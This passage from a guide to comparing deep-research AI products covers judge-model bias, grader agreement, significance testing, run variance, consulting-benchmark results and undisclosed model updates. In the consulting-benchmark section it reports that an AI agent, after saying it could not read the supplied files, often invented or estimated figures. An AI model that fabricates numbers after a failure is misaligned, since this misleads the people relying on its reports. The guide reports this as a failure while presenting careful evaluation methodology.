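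Both comparisons offer some evidence that judges don't strongly favor reports from their own model. When Wang and colleagues regraded the DeepResearchEval reports with GPT-5, Gemini still came first and seven of the nine products kept their places. This doesn't settle the question, because GPT-5 apparently used criteria that Gemini had written, and Gemini's reports were the longest. In CompareDR, GPT Researcher ran on the same model as the judge and came only sixth.

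Wu and colleagues also had three judges grade ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and LongCat on 20 tasks. DeepSeek's ranking matched GPT-5.5's exactly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a rank correlation with it of only 0.4. The Gemini judge put LongCat above ChatGPT and Claude. The published correlations imply that it left Gemini's own product in last place. Choosing this judge would therefore have changed the winner without helping Gemini. (With only four products, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that just two of the six pairs changed order.)

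An AI judge doesn't necessarily favour its own company's systems. Han and Kim had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies that people had already voted on. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more each judge favoured a company's systems than the voters did. The last column is the figure for the judge's own company minus the judge's average for the other four companies, which include Mistral and Alibaba.

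| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Own company minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | +19.3 |

Three of the five judges favoured their own company. Haiku disfavoured its own, and Luna favoured Anthropic far more than any judge favoured its own maker. Luna's ranking of the nine systems correlated at only 0.17 with the voters' ranking, against 0.89 for both Haiku and Flash-Lite. But Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

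An evaluator can run the same test on deep-research reports:

1. Choose judges from at least three companies, including one with no product in the comparison.
2. Have every judge compare the same pairs in both orders, with product names hidden.
3. Have people compare at least some of those pairs.
4. For each judge and company, subtract the people's win rate from the judge's.
5. Check whether the figure for the judge's own company stands out, as in the last column above.

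Without human verdicts, a judge's preference for its own answers can be measured against other judges' rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for a preference at the level of model families and found none. A judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard, so the test should also check whether it would choose a similar model's wrong answer just as often, a control introduced in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

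Hiding names from the judge takes little effort, but it may not help much. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and removing the labels eliminated self-preference. In the medical study, however, showing or hiding the names changed the effect by only about 8%. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly.

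Adding judges doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Han and Kim's two best judges, from different companies, made the same mistake on one of 23 system comparisons. A majority vote of all five judges produced a worse ranking than either of those two alone.

### How far experts agree

Human graders often disagree too. Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank reports in sets of three. Two experts ranked each of 200 sets, and they agreed on only 55.0% of the resulting 600 pairs.

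Much of the disagreement came from pairs where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say agreement rises to 82.9% if these pairs get half credit, but half credit could raise agreement from 55.0% to at most 77.5%. They presumably gave full credit, in which case the experts chose opposite winners for about 17% of the pairs. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, found a similar pattern. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time.

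Hwang and colleagues then compared the experts' preferences with the scores from an LLM-judged benchmark. The first three rows below use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The other rows give the share of pairs with the same verdict.

| What they compared | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
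| Ranking without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Verdicts based on the overall score | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Verdicts based on coverage alone | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Verdicts based on relevance alone | 34.5% | 35.2% |

Graders agree more about systems than about individual reports because errors tend to cancel out over many questions. A judge model could therefore be good enough to rank products over 200 tasks but not to decide between two reports on a single task.

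An overall preference is also a poor test of a single metric. In one experiment, experts' choice of the better report overall matched the benchmark's coverage score for only 25.0% of pairs. When the same experts rated coverage directly, agreement rose to 58.3%. An evaluator testing whether a judge can tell if a report gives the current heat-pump grant should ask people that exact question.

Agreement also depends on how much the products differ in quality. When one system was clearly better, the experts agreed with each other 73.1% of the time and with the benchmark 83.7%. For two good systems of similar quality, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. CompareDR's 86.25% therefore doesn't mean that its judge would do as well when a buyer is choosing between similarly good products.

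The benchmark agreed less often with experts who graded answers to their own questions (57.3% of 75 pairs) than with experts on nearby subjects (65.0% of 60 pairs). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge model can imitate a general researcher better than a specialist, but with so few pairs, the gap could be chance. The experts also had different priorities, with one caring most about relevance and coverage and another about citations and relevance, so relying on a single expert is risky.

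Graders spend most of their time reading. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes for three reports, or 90 minutes if they also rated each metric, and earned an average of $31 an hour. At those rates, grading 200 sets of three reports twice costs nearly $10,000 without the metric ratings. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, specialists took over an hour on average per comparison.

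Graders who read long reports all day will probably start to skim. It makes sense to limit them to four or five comparisons a day and shuffle the pairs so that the same product isn't always last. Repeating one of the first day's pairs on the last day, with the two reports in reverse order, gives a rough check on whether their standards have slipped.

### When a judge model may replace people

People should grade everything in a small comparison. Four products with five runs each produce 30 pairs if graders compare only reports from the same round. At about half an hour per pair, two graders need 30 hours in total, which costs about $930 at Hwang and colleagues' rate. Hiring lawyers or doctors as graders would cost far more, but choosing the wrong product for their work would also cost far more.

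When there are hundreds of pairs to grade, a judge model can do most of the grading if it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other on the same pairs. A fixed target such as 80% would be too strict for products of similar quality and too lenient for very different ones. GDPval's automated grader came fairly close to human agreement, matching experts 66% of the time, while the experts matched each other 71% of the time.

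*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test that needs only a modest number of human verdicts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to cases where different people grade different items. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough.

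A reasonable minimum is therefore 100 randomly chosen pairs, each graded by at least two people, covering every product and type of task. That gives about 17 pairs per match-up when comparing four products, but fewer than three when comparing nine. An evaluator comparing many products needs a larger sample to check whether the judge is unfair to one of them.

After the judge model passes its test against human graders, people should still grade the pairs where its verdict changes with the order of the reports, and the pairs that compare top products with nearly equal results. They should also grade a sample of its ties and narrow wins, since CompareDR's method missed every tie. The judge needs a new test against human graders if the model, its instructions or the type of task changes.

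## Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose product A succeeds at a task in 50% of its runs and product B in 70%. If an evaluator runs each product once, there is a 35% chance that only B succeeds (0.7 × 0.5) and a 15% chance that only A does (0.5 × 0.3). The other 50% of the time they tie, because both succeed or both fail. A, the weaker product, therefore wins 30% of the comparisons that aren't ties.

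With five runs each, many of the ties turn into wins for B. B then leads in 64% of comparisons and A in 16%. Even with 20 runs each, A still leads in about 7%.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time between equally good products. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, and 80% is the usual target. By these standards, detecting the gap between A and B on this one task takes about 93 runs of each product. At $1 to $3 per run, Google's typical price for its standard agent, that would cost $93 to $279 per product, not including the work of grading the reports.

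### What extra runs, tasks and graders can fix

Chance affects a comparison in three ways. The same product gives different answers to the same request. One product may be better at market reports and the other at legal ones, so the gap between their scores depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose. And two graders can give the same report different scores.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two and points out that averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first. The same reasoning extends to graders. With $N$ tasks, $K$ runs of each product per task and $G$ graders per report, the standard error of the average gap between two products (roughly, how far the measured gap typically is from the true one) is

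$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{grader}}^2}{KG}\right)}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the amount of variation from that source. A measured gap usually needs to be about twice the standard error to count as significant. The table uses invented values of 10 points for tasks, 20 for runs and 10 for graders.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Graders per report | Total runs per product | Standard error |
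|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 10.5 |

Adding a second grader barely helps here, because grading accounts for little of the variation. Fifty runs are more informative spread over 50 tasks than over ten. Running a single task 50 times is the worst choice for supporting a claim about research in general, because it can't show how the products would do on other tasks.

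However, a company that needs the same kind of memo every month may care only about that task. The task term then drops out of the formula, and the standard error in the last row falls from 10.5 to 3.2. An evaluator with one shared task can therefore reach a firm conclusion, but only about that task.

The formula also assumes that graders make independent errors. If they all prefer long reports, adding graders or tasks will only measure that preference more precisely.

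### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one set of programming problems, using three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per problem could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice most predictable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

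Research agents also depend on what their searches return. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training such agents, reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results when given the same query twice within a short interval, and that the differences were larger a week later. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran every test three times. When they supplied the papers, the standard deviation on one of their measures was at most 0.43 points. Scores varied more when the agents had to find the papers themselves, but the same products remained strongest and weakest.

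Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measure how much an agent's answers, findings and citations change between runs. For answers, the measure is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a product answers the Halvern question five times and gives €416.7 million three times and €444.4 million twice, six of the ten pairs disagree, so the measure is 0.6. For citations, the measure for one pair of reports is

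$$1-\frac{\text{citations in both reports}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of citations in the two reports. Two reports with ten citations each, four of them shared, also score 0.6. Neither measure needs an answer key, so an evaluator can use both on a closed product.

Zhai and colleagues made one part of an open agent random at a time and kept the rest as predictable as possible. Two runs gave different final answers 58% of the time when only the summary of the first search results was random, and 28% of the time when only the third summary was random. Making every summary random gave 59%, hardly more than the first one alone, so early differences matter most.

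An evaluator can measure variation in grading by having the same reports graded again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, did this with an LLM judge. Repeating both the runs and the grading gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models, while regrading old runs gave 0.95 and 0.8. The judge may therefore account for much of the variation between complete repeats.

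Evaluators should be especially careful with claims about which product suits which task. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make discoveries in simulated worlds, gave DeepSeek and Gemini three attempts at each of its 80 worlds, and GPT and Claude three attempts at one world from each subject area. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the variation between attempts at the same world was 63% as large as the variation that seemed specific to an agent on a particular world. For GPT and Claude, it was larger. So if Claude beats Gemini on the one finance task in a comparison and loses on the one legal task, that may have little to do with finance or law.

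### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average can also hide how consistent a product is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of those six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

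$$\text{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. Any four of those six answers will include at least one right answer, but the chance that four picked at random are all right is only 33%.

The questions come in families of four close variants. The last column of the table gives the chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

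| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on the first measure to 29.4 on the second because small differences in error rate compound over 16 tries. The margins of error grow too, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the second measure is better for distinguishing the models.

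If Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 49% of questions (0.956 to the power of 16). It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the lost points came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a task can reveal that a model sometimes fails it, but a model that fails every time will look consistent until the evaluator tries another task.

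The variants also show how misleading a single question can be. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. Kelly and colleagues had checked the family by hand and found no ambiguity.

An evaluator with one shared task can borrow this idea by writing three or four versions of it. For Halvern, another version could put the misleading sales in a different region or give the exchange rate in euros per dollar instead of dollars per euro. These versions would show whether a product's success depends on a detail of the original. Because they are closely related, the evaluator should treat them as one family rather than as separate tasks.

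Kelly and colleagues' questions needed no tools and only one reply. A research agent makes dozens of searches, so its results probably vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating the sample size needed. They also recommend reporting both the chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows this advice. The chance of succeeding every time matters more to a company that will use every report without much checking.

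### Comparing products task by task

Two systems should answer the same questions, and the analysis should pair their results. In Wang's example, B scores 60% on this year's exam and A scored 50% on last year's, but last year's exam may just have been harder. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, the gap between two models that each get about half right must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces the required gap to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to 2 to 4.

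McNemar's test does this for pass-or-fail results. It ignores tasks on which both products pass or both fail, because these say nothing about which is better. In the first release of their consulting benchmark, Asthana and colleagues accepted nine of Gemini's reports and four of o3's on the same 42 tasks:

| | Gemini accepted | Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|
| o3 accepted | 3 | 1 |
| o3 rejected | 6 | 32 |

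Only seven tasks separated the two, and Gemini won six of them. If the products were equally good, each of the seven would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, is

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{7}{0}+\binom{7}{1}}{2^7}=0.125.$$

This is well above 5%, even though Gemini had more than twice as many accepted reports.

For scores, an evaluator can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each difference. Suppose B's lead over A on eight tasks is +12, +3, −2, +8, −5, +15, +6 and +1 points. The evaluator ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs, and adds up the ranks for each product. The ranks for A's two wins, 2 and 4, add up to 6, and the ranks for B's six wins add up to 30. If the products were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. B's average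 lead of 4.75 points is therefore not significant.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the average gap. A computer draws eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and averages their gaps. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Here the interval runs from just above zero to about nine points, so B appears to be ahead. The Wilcoxon result is safer to rely on, because bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few tasks.

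The evaluator has to resample independent units. If each product did every task five times, the bootstrap should draw whole tasks, each with all its runs. Kelly and colleagues resample whole families for the same reason. Treating five runs of ten tasks as 50 separate tasks would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. With only one task, a bootstrap can resample only that task's runs, so it can support only a claim about that task.

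### How many tasks are enough

For a pass-or-fail comparison, the number of tasks depends on the gap $g$ that the evaluator wants to detect and the share of tasks $d$ on which the two products get different results:

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}.$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. If the products disagree on 20% of tasks and the true gap is 10 points, B alone passes 15% of the tasks and A alone passes 5%. Then

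$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.20}+0.84\sqrt{0.19}\right)^2}{0.01}\approx 155.$$

| Gap to detect | Products disagree on 20% of tasks | Products disagree on 40% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 37 | 77 |
| 10 points | 155 | 312 |
| 5 points | About 625 | About 1,250 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Giving both products the same tasks greatly reduces the number needed. If the products did different tasks, and one passed 50% and the other 60%, each would need to do about 387 tasks to detect the difference.

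A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic. In the first release of the consulting benchmark, the three pairs of products disagreed on 17%, 19% and 31% of tasks. An evaluator can estimate the rate in a small trial and then decide whether the full comparison is affordable. If it isn't, the evaluator can look only for large gaps, or grade on a continuous scale, which gives more information per report than a pass or a fail.

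### Testing several pairs

Comparing every pair of four products takes six tests. If all four were equally good and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The tests aren't quite independent, because each product appears in three of them, but the risk is still much higher than 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the six pairs needs a p-value below 0.0083. In Holm's less strict version, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. If the six values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, one difference is significant under Bonferroni and three under Holm. *SciLENS* (2026), which presents an agent for finding scientific evidence, averages five runs and uses Wilcoxon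 tests with Holm's correction across six benchmarks.

In the dated file, the evaluator should name the main measure and the pairs to test. Someone who tests the average, pass rate, citation score and number of wins but reports only the significant result has still run four tests per pair, so a correction for six tests won't be enough.

### The management-consulting benchmark

Asthana and colleagues at Deccan AI published a benchmark that illustrates most of these problems. The current version has 70 consulting tasks written by experts, each with two to four files. Some restrict the agent to certain sources or have the relevant facts buried in mostly irrelevant files. Others require a complicated format or leave the agent to work out what to calculate. In the remaining eight, one small error ruins the whole result.

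Many tasks contain traps. In one, an Indian maker of car parts wants 10% of the EU market within five years, and the agent must recommend whether to enter. According to a note in a spreadsheet, the company can only export. An agent that misses the note may propose a factory or a joint venture and recommend entry. The expert calculated that exports could bring in 13 to 30.5 billion rupees, short of the 43.5 billion target, so the correct recommendation is not to enter. Other traps include tables in different units and misnamed product lines.

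The three systems were OpenAI's o3 deep research, Google's deep-research agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Each did every task once, which gave 210 reports. Former consultants checked each report against about 15 verifiers on average. They also scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accurate data, rigorous analysis, relevance, correct execution and usable format. If $V$ is the percentage of verifiers that a report passes and $\bar r$ is its average on the five criteria, the combined score is

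$$\text{score}=0.5\,V+0.5\times\frac{\bar r}{3}\times100,$$

unless any criterion has a zero, in which case the whole score is zero. Acceptance is a separate decision, based on the thresholds given earlier (80% of the verifiers, an average of 2.5 and no zeros).

A rejected report can outscore an accepted one. A report that satisfies 90% of the verifiers and gets criterion scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 averages 2.4 on the criteria and is rejected, but its combined score is 85. A report that satisfies 80% of the verifiers and gets criterion scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 averages 2.6 and is accepted with a combined score of 83.3. If the first report's 1 were a 0, its combined score would be zero.

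| 70-task version | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Average on the criteria (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Accepted reports | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Reports with at least one zero | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Total zeros | 35 | 74 | 62 |

o3's lead of 22.9 points over Claude on the combined score is significant (p < 0.001), even after a Bonferroni correction. Having only one run per task doesn't undermine this result, because luck in individual runs already adds to the variation between tasks that the test takes into account.

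o3 had two more accepted reports than either rival, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.5 for a difference of two, no matter which tasks the accepted reports came from. If o3 and a rival had different outcomes on 20% of tasks, the 95% interval for the gap runs from o3 being about 8 points behind to 13 points ahead. The products may be equally good by this measure, or one may be considerably better. Detecting a true gap of 2.9 points would take about 1,900 tasks. For a buyer, the more useful result is that experts rejected at least 84% of each product's reports.

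Statistical significance also doesn't explain why agents differ. In the first release, a language model sorted the graders' comments and found that Claude had reported being unable to read the files on 20 of 42 tasks, and had often then invented or estimated figures. The count was one for o3 and two for Gemini. Asthana and colleagues treat this as Claude's failure. Inventing figures certainly is, but the trouble reading the files may have come partly from how the test supplied them. If so, some of Claude's deficit might disappear in another setup, however small the p-value.

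One expert graded each report, and a second could confirm, correct or return the grades. This catches mistakes but doesn't measure how closely two experts would agree if they graded separately. In the first release, the product with the highest combined score was also the one the expert named as best on 38 of 42 tasks. The same person presumably gave the grades and named the best product, so the match shows that the formula reflects that expert's opinion but doesn't show whether other experts would share it.

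### One set of grades, several winners

On the 70 tasks, o3 had the highest average, but Gemini produced the best report on more tasks than any other agent (26.3, with ties shared). Different ways of summarising the results also gave different winners in the first release, where the split was even sharper.

| 42-task version | o3 | Gemini | Claude | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 62.6 | 56.9 | 42.0 | o3 |
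| Accepted reports | 4 (9.5%) | 9 (21.4%) | 4 (9.5%) | Gemini |
| Tasks with the best combined score | 10 | 19 | 13 | Gemini |
| Required output files produced | 30% | 10% | 90% | Claude |

o3 won the fewest tasks and still had the highest average. This can happen if one product scores 90, 90 and 0 on three tasks and another scores 70 each time. The first wins two of the three tasks, but the second has the better average, 70 against 60. A manager who can discard bad reports and try again might prefer the first product, while one who has to use whatever arrives would prefer the second.

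The rule about zeros also affects the margin. Without it, Claude's score in the first release rises from 42.0 to 50.7, Gemini's rises from 56.9 to 59.1, and o3's stays at 62.6. The order doesn't change, but o3's lead over Claude shrinks from 20.7 points to 11.9.

In the first release, all ten of o3's zeros came from two reports, each of which got zero on all five criteria. The same happened on the 70 tasks, where all 35 of its zeros came from seven reports. Such total failures were rare, but they suggest a less reassuring pattern than the one Asthana and colleagues describe, in which o3 fails proportionally rather than catastrophically on one criterion.

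### What changed between the two releases

o3 led the combined score in both releases and Claude came last in both, but Gemini's advantage on acceptance disappeared.

| Accepted reports | 42 tasks | 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4 (9.5%) | 11 (15.7%) |
| Gemini | 9 (21.4%) | 9 (12.9%) |
| Claude | 4 (9.5%) | 9 (12.9%) |

Someone who read only the first release might have chosen Gemini because it had more than twice as many accepted reports as either rival. But even then, neither lead was statistically significant. Gemini's lead over o3 had a p-value of 0.125, and its lead over Claude, nine tasks to four, had a p-value of 0.267.

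Still, the second release isn't a clean repeat of the first. If the original 42 tasks, reports and grades had carried over unchanged, Gemini would have had no accepted reports on the 28 new tasks, while o3 would have had seven and Claude five. The new tasks may have suited Gemini badly, or some of the old reports or grades may have changed. To tell which, an evaluator would need the results for each original task in both releases, and new runs of those tasks under the same grading rules.

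The later release also has errors in its text, though its tables give the correct figures. One passage ranks the products Claude, Gemini, o3 on the combined score, the reverse of their order in both releases. According to another, Gemini's 74 zeros outnumber the other two products' combined, but those total 97. The claim was true of the first release, where Gemini had 41 zeros and the others had 40 between them.

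## What a comparison of opaque products can and cannot show

A statistically significant lead shows that one product did better than another on certain tasks, with certain settings, over a few days. Readers usually also want to know why that product did better, whether it is still better, and whether it would be better for their own work.

### Why a product wins

*DRACO* compares Perplexity's agent with the same Claude models using Anthropic's own search and code tools. With Opus 4.6, Perplexity's agent scored 70.5% and the model with Anthropic's tools scored 59.8%. With the older Opus 4.5, the scores were 67.2% and 46.7%. Perplexity's system therefore added about 11 points with the newer model and 20 with the older one. But that system combines a harness, a search index, page access and a budget, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

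The figures for time and text processed don't settle the matter either.

| System | Input tokens per task | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, on Opus 4.6 | 779,000 | 4 | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 691,000 | 3 | 59.8% |
| Gemini | 316,000 | 10 | 59.0% |
| OpenAI, on o3 | 45,000 | 30 | 52.1% |

OpenAI's agent took seven times as long as Perplexity's and processed about a seventeenth as much text, so it may have lost because it read too little. But Claude with the simpler tools processed nearly as much text as Perplexity's agent and still scored 11 points lower. (The counts may include the same text several times, if a harness sends it to the model again at each step.)

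The safest claims are about the whole product rather than its parts. An evaluator who needs a cause can run a matched-tools comparison or change the one part that users control. For the heat-pump task, the evaluator could attach the decisive documents to the request and run every product again. If the gap disappears, the losing product probably had trouble finding or opening those documents. If the gap remains, the product probably has trouble using what it reads.

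### Products that change under the same name

Companies announce some product changes, such as the February 2026 update that moved ChatGPT's agent to GPT-5.2, but make others silently. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in March 2023 noticed that it followed instructions differently and that its coding style had changed, although OpenAI had announced no update. The change was discovered through forum posts about a week after it began, and no automatic monitoring caught it.

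Forum posts are weak evidence that a model has changed, because a user who gets two odd answers in a row may blame an update when it was only chance. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) has much better evidence. It tracked 189 endpoints (the addresses where software reaches a model) from ten providers for over four months, sending each a tiny request every hour and recording the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. It flagged a change only if its measure of the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, and still concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, for open models as well as closed ones.

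An evaluator can't use this method on a finished report because the report doesn't contain those probabilities. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a provider can update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint. A research agent also has a harness and a search index that can change. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system a company documents may therefore not be the one it serves, which makes a published evaluation weaker evidence about the product on sale.

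The practical remedy is a set of anchor tasks, which the evaluator keeps unpublished and repeats at the start and end of the comparison and perhaps monthly after that. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, has a simple statistic for comparing two dates:

$$D=\Pr[\text{type of outcome before}\neq\text{type of outcome after}]$$

The type of outcome might be an answer or a refusal. If three of 20 anchor tasks switch from an answer to a refusal, *D* is 0.15. But *D* does not detect a change in the answer itself, as *RADE* acknowledges. A product that used to give €416.7 million for the Halvern task and now gives €444.4 million has still answered, so the evaluator has to track correctness too.

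Both measures need a baseline, because a product's results vary between runs even when the product hasn't changed. If a product gets a task right 80% of the time, two runs will give one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With 20 anchor tasks and five runs of each, a fall from 80% to 60% correct is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. A fall to 75% could easily be chance. At Google's typical prices, those 100 runs cost $100 to $300.

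It helps if some anchors use only attached files and others require a search for old facts. If results change only on the search anchors, the likely cause is a change in the search index or the web. When anchor results change partway through a comparison, the evaluator should report the runs before and after the change separately, or start again.

### One profession's tasks do not stand for another's

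The winner in one field can lose in another. The table gives scores from *DRACO* in four of its ten fields.

| Field | Perplexity, on Opus 4.6 | Perplexity, on Opus 4.5 | Gemini | OpenAI, on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 71.0% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 42.1% |
| Law | 90.2% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 66.7% |
| Medicine | 80.5% | 73.6% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Hard-to-find facts | 58.1% | 68.4% | 62.8% | 54.5% |

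Gemini beat OpenAI's agent by 17 points in law and trailed it by 6 in medicine. Perplexity led the best outside system by 21.6 points in finance but by only 1.6 in law, where Claude with simpler tools was close behind. The newer model raised Perplexity's finance score by 15 points and lowered its score for hard-to-find facts by 10. An update could therefore improve the product for a bank while making it less useful to a journalist.

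With 100 tasks in ten fields, though, each field has only about ten, so some of this pattern is surely chance. Huang and colleagues found a much steadier order in DRBench Pro, where Claude Opus 5 led in every field but one of 24, the exception being literature, where o3 came first on six tasks. But all their tasks test the same skill, which is covering a subject broadly and deeply, so this result shows only that a leader at that skill can keep its lead when the subject changes.

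Which agent does best can depend on the kind of work, even within one profession. On the AI-research questions in ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues found that Gemini did best on technical details, while OpenAI's agent led on literature reviews and open-ended advice. An evaluator who tests only one task should name both the profession and the kind of work in the claim. A broader claim requires enough tasks of each kind to report their results separately.

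### Terms of use

A company's terms may restrict what an evaluator can test or publish. They can also change, and may differ between an app, an API and a business account. Before the first run, the evaluator should read the current terms for every account in the comparison, which for the products here means those of Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Manus, and save a dated copy. The main points to check are:

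- whether the terms allow benchmarking and the publication of results
- whether software may operate the app, or only a person
- whether the evaluator may republish whole reports
- whether there are limits on using the outputs to build or train a competing product
- what the company may do with uploaded files, including an unpublished task and its key

If a clause in a provider's terms is unclear, it's better to ask the company in writing before publication. Permission to use a report may not include permission to republish it. Wu and colleagues state that the reports they collected for CompareDR remain subject to the providers' terms and other people's rights. An evaluator who can't publish the reports may still be able to publish the scores and the grader's reasons, and to let a reviewer inspect the reports privately.

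### Four studies, four rankings

The table shows how four products ranked in four studies. The DeepResearchEval ranks are for report quality, and the ResearcherBench ranks are for rubric scores.

| Study | Gemini | OpenAI | Grok | Manus | Judge | Tasks | Date of reports or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearcherBench (Xu and colleagues) | 2nd of 5 (2.5 Pro) | 1st | 4th and 5th (Grok 3 DeepSearch and DeeperSearch) | Not tested | o3-mini | 65 questions on AI research | March–April 2025 |
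| DeepResearchEval (Wang and colleagues) | 1st of 9 (2.5 Pro) | 3rd | 6th (Grok 4) | 8th | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 tasks in ten fields | August–November 2025 |
| *MiroEval*, text-only | 5th of 13 (3.1 Pro) | 2nd | 13th | 11th (1.6 Max) | Three GPT-5 models | 70 tasks | March 2026 |
| CompareDR (Wu and colleagues) | 8th of 9 (3.7 Flash) | 1st (GPT-6) | Not tested | Not tested | GPT-5.5 | 40 tasks, half in Chinese | About September 2026 |

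Much of Gemini's fall from first of nine to eighth of nine comes from a change in which products were compared. The two studies have only four products in common: Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen. Among those four, Gemini went from first to third. (It was second among them in *MiroEval*.) The other five products changed, with Kimi, LongCat and others replacing products such as Grok and Manus.

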